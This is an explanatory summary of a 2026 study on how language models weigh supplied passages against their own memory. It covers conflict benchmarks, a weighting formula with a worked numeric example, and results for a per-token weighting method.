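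In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two similar tests built from Natural Questions. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in the passage with a different name, and NQ-Synth replaces it with the model's own answer, so that the passage and the model's memory agree. The researchers object that these tests fix in advance which questions count as conflicts, without checking what the particular model would answer from memory. Their own test first asks for each fact in three wordings, and counts it as known only if the model gets all three right.

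They used it to examine methods that adjust how much a model relies on a supplied text. Many of these methods fit one formula:

P(answer) ∝ P(answer from memory)^(1 − τ) × P(answer with the text)^τ

With τ = 0 the model ignores the text, and with τ = 1 it answers as it normally would after reading it. Most methods set τ above 1, which exaggerates the effect of the text. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 from memory and a false one 0.2, and a misleading passage changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. With τ = 0.5, the right answer has a probability of 0.62 and is still the more likely one. With τ = 1.5, its probability drops to 0.21. Setting τ to 1.5 would help if the memory were wrong and the passage right, so no fixed value works in both cases. When the passage was wrong, existing methods kept the right answer less than 6% of the time. A method that chooses τ separately for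 each token, based on whether the model is more confident with the text or without it, kept it 16% to 33% of the time.
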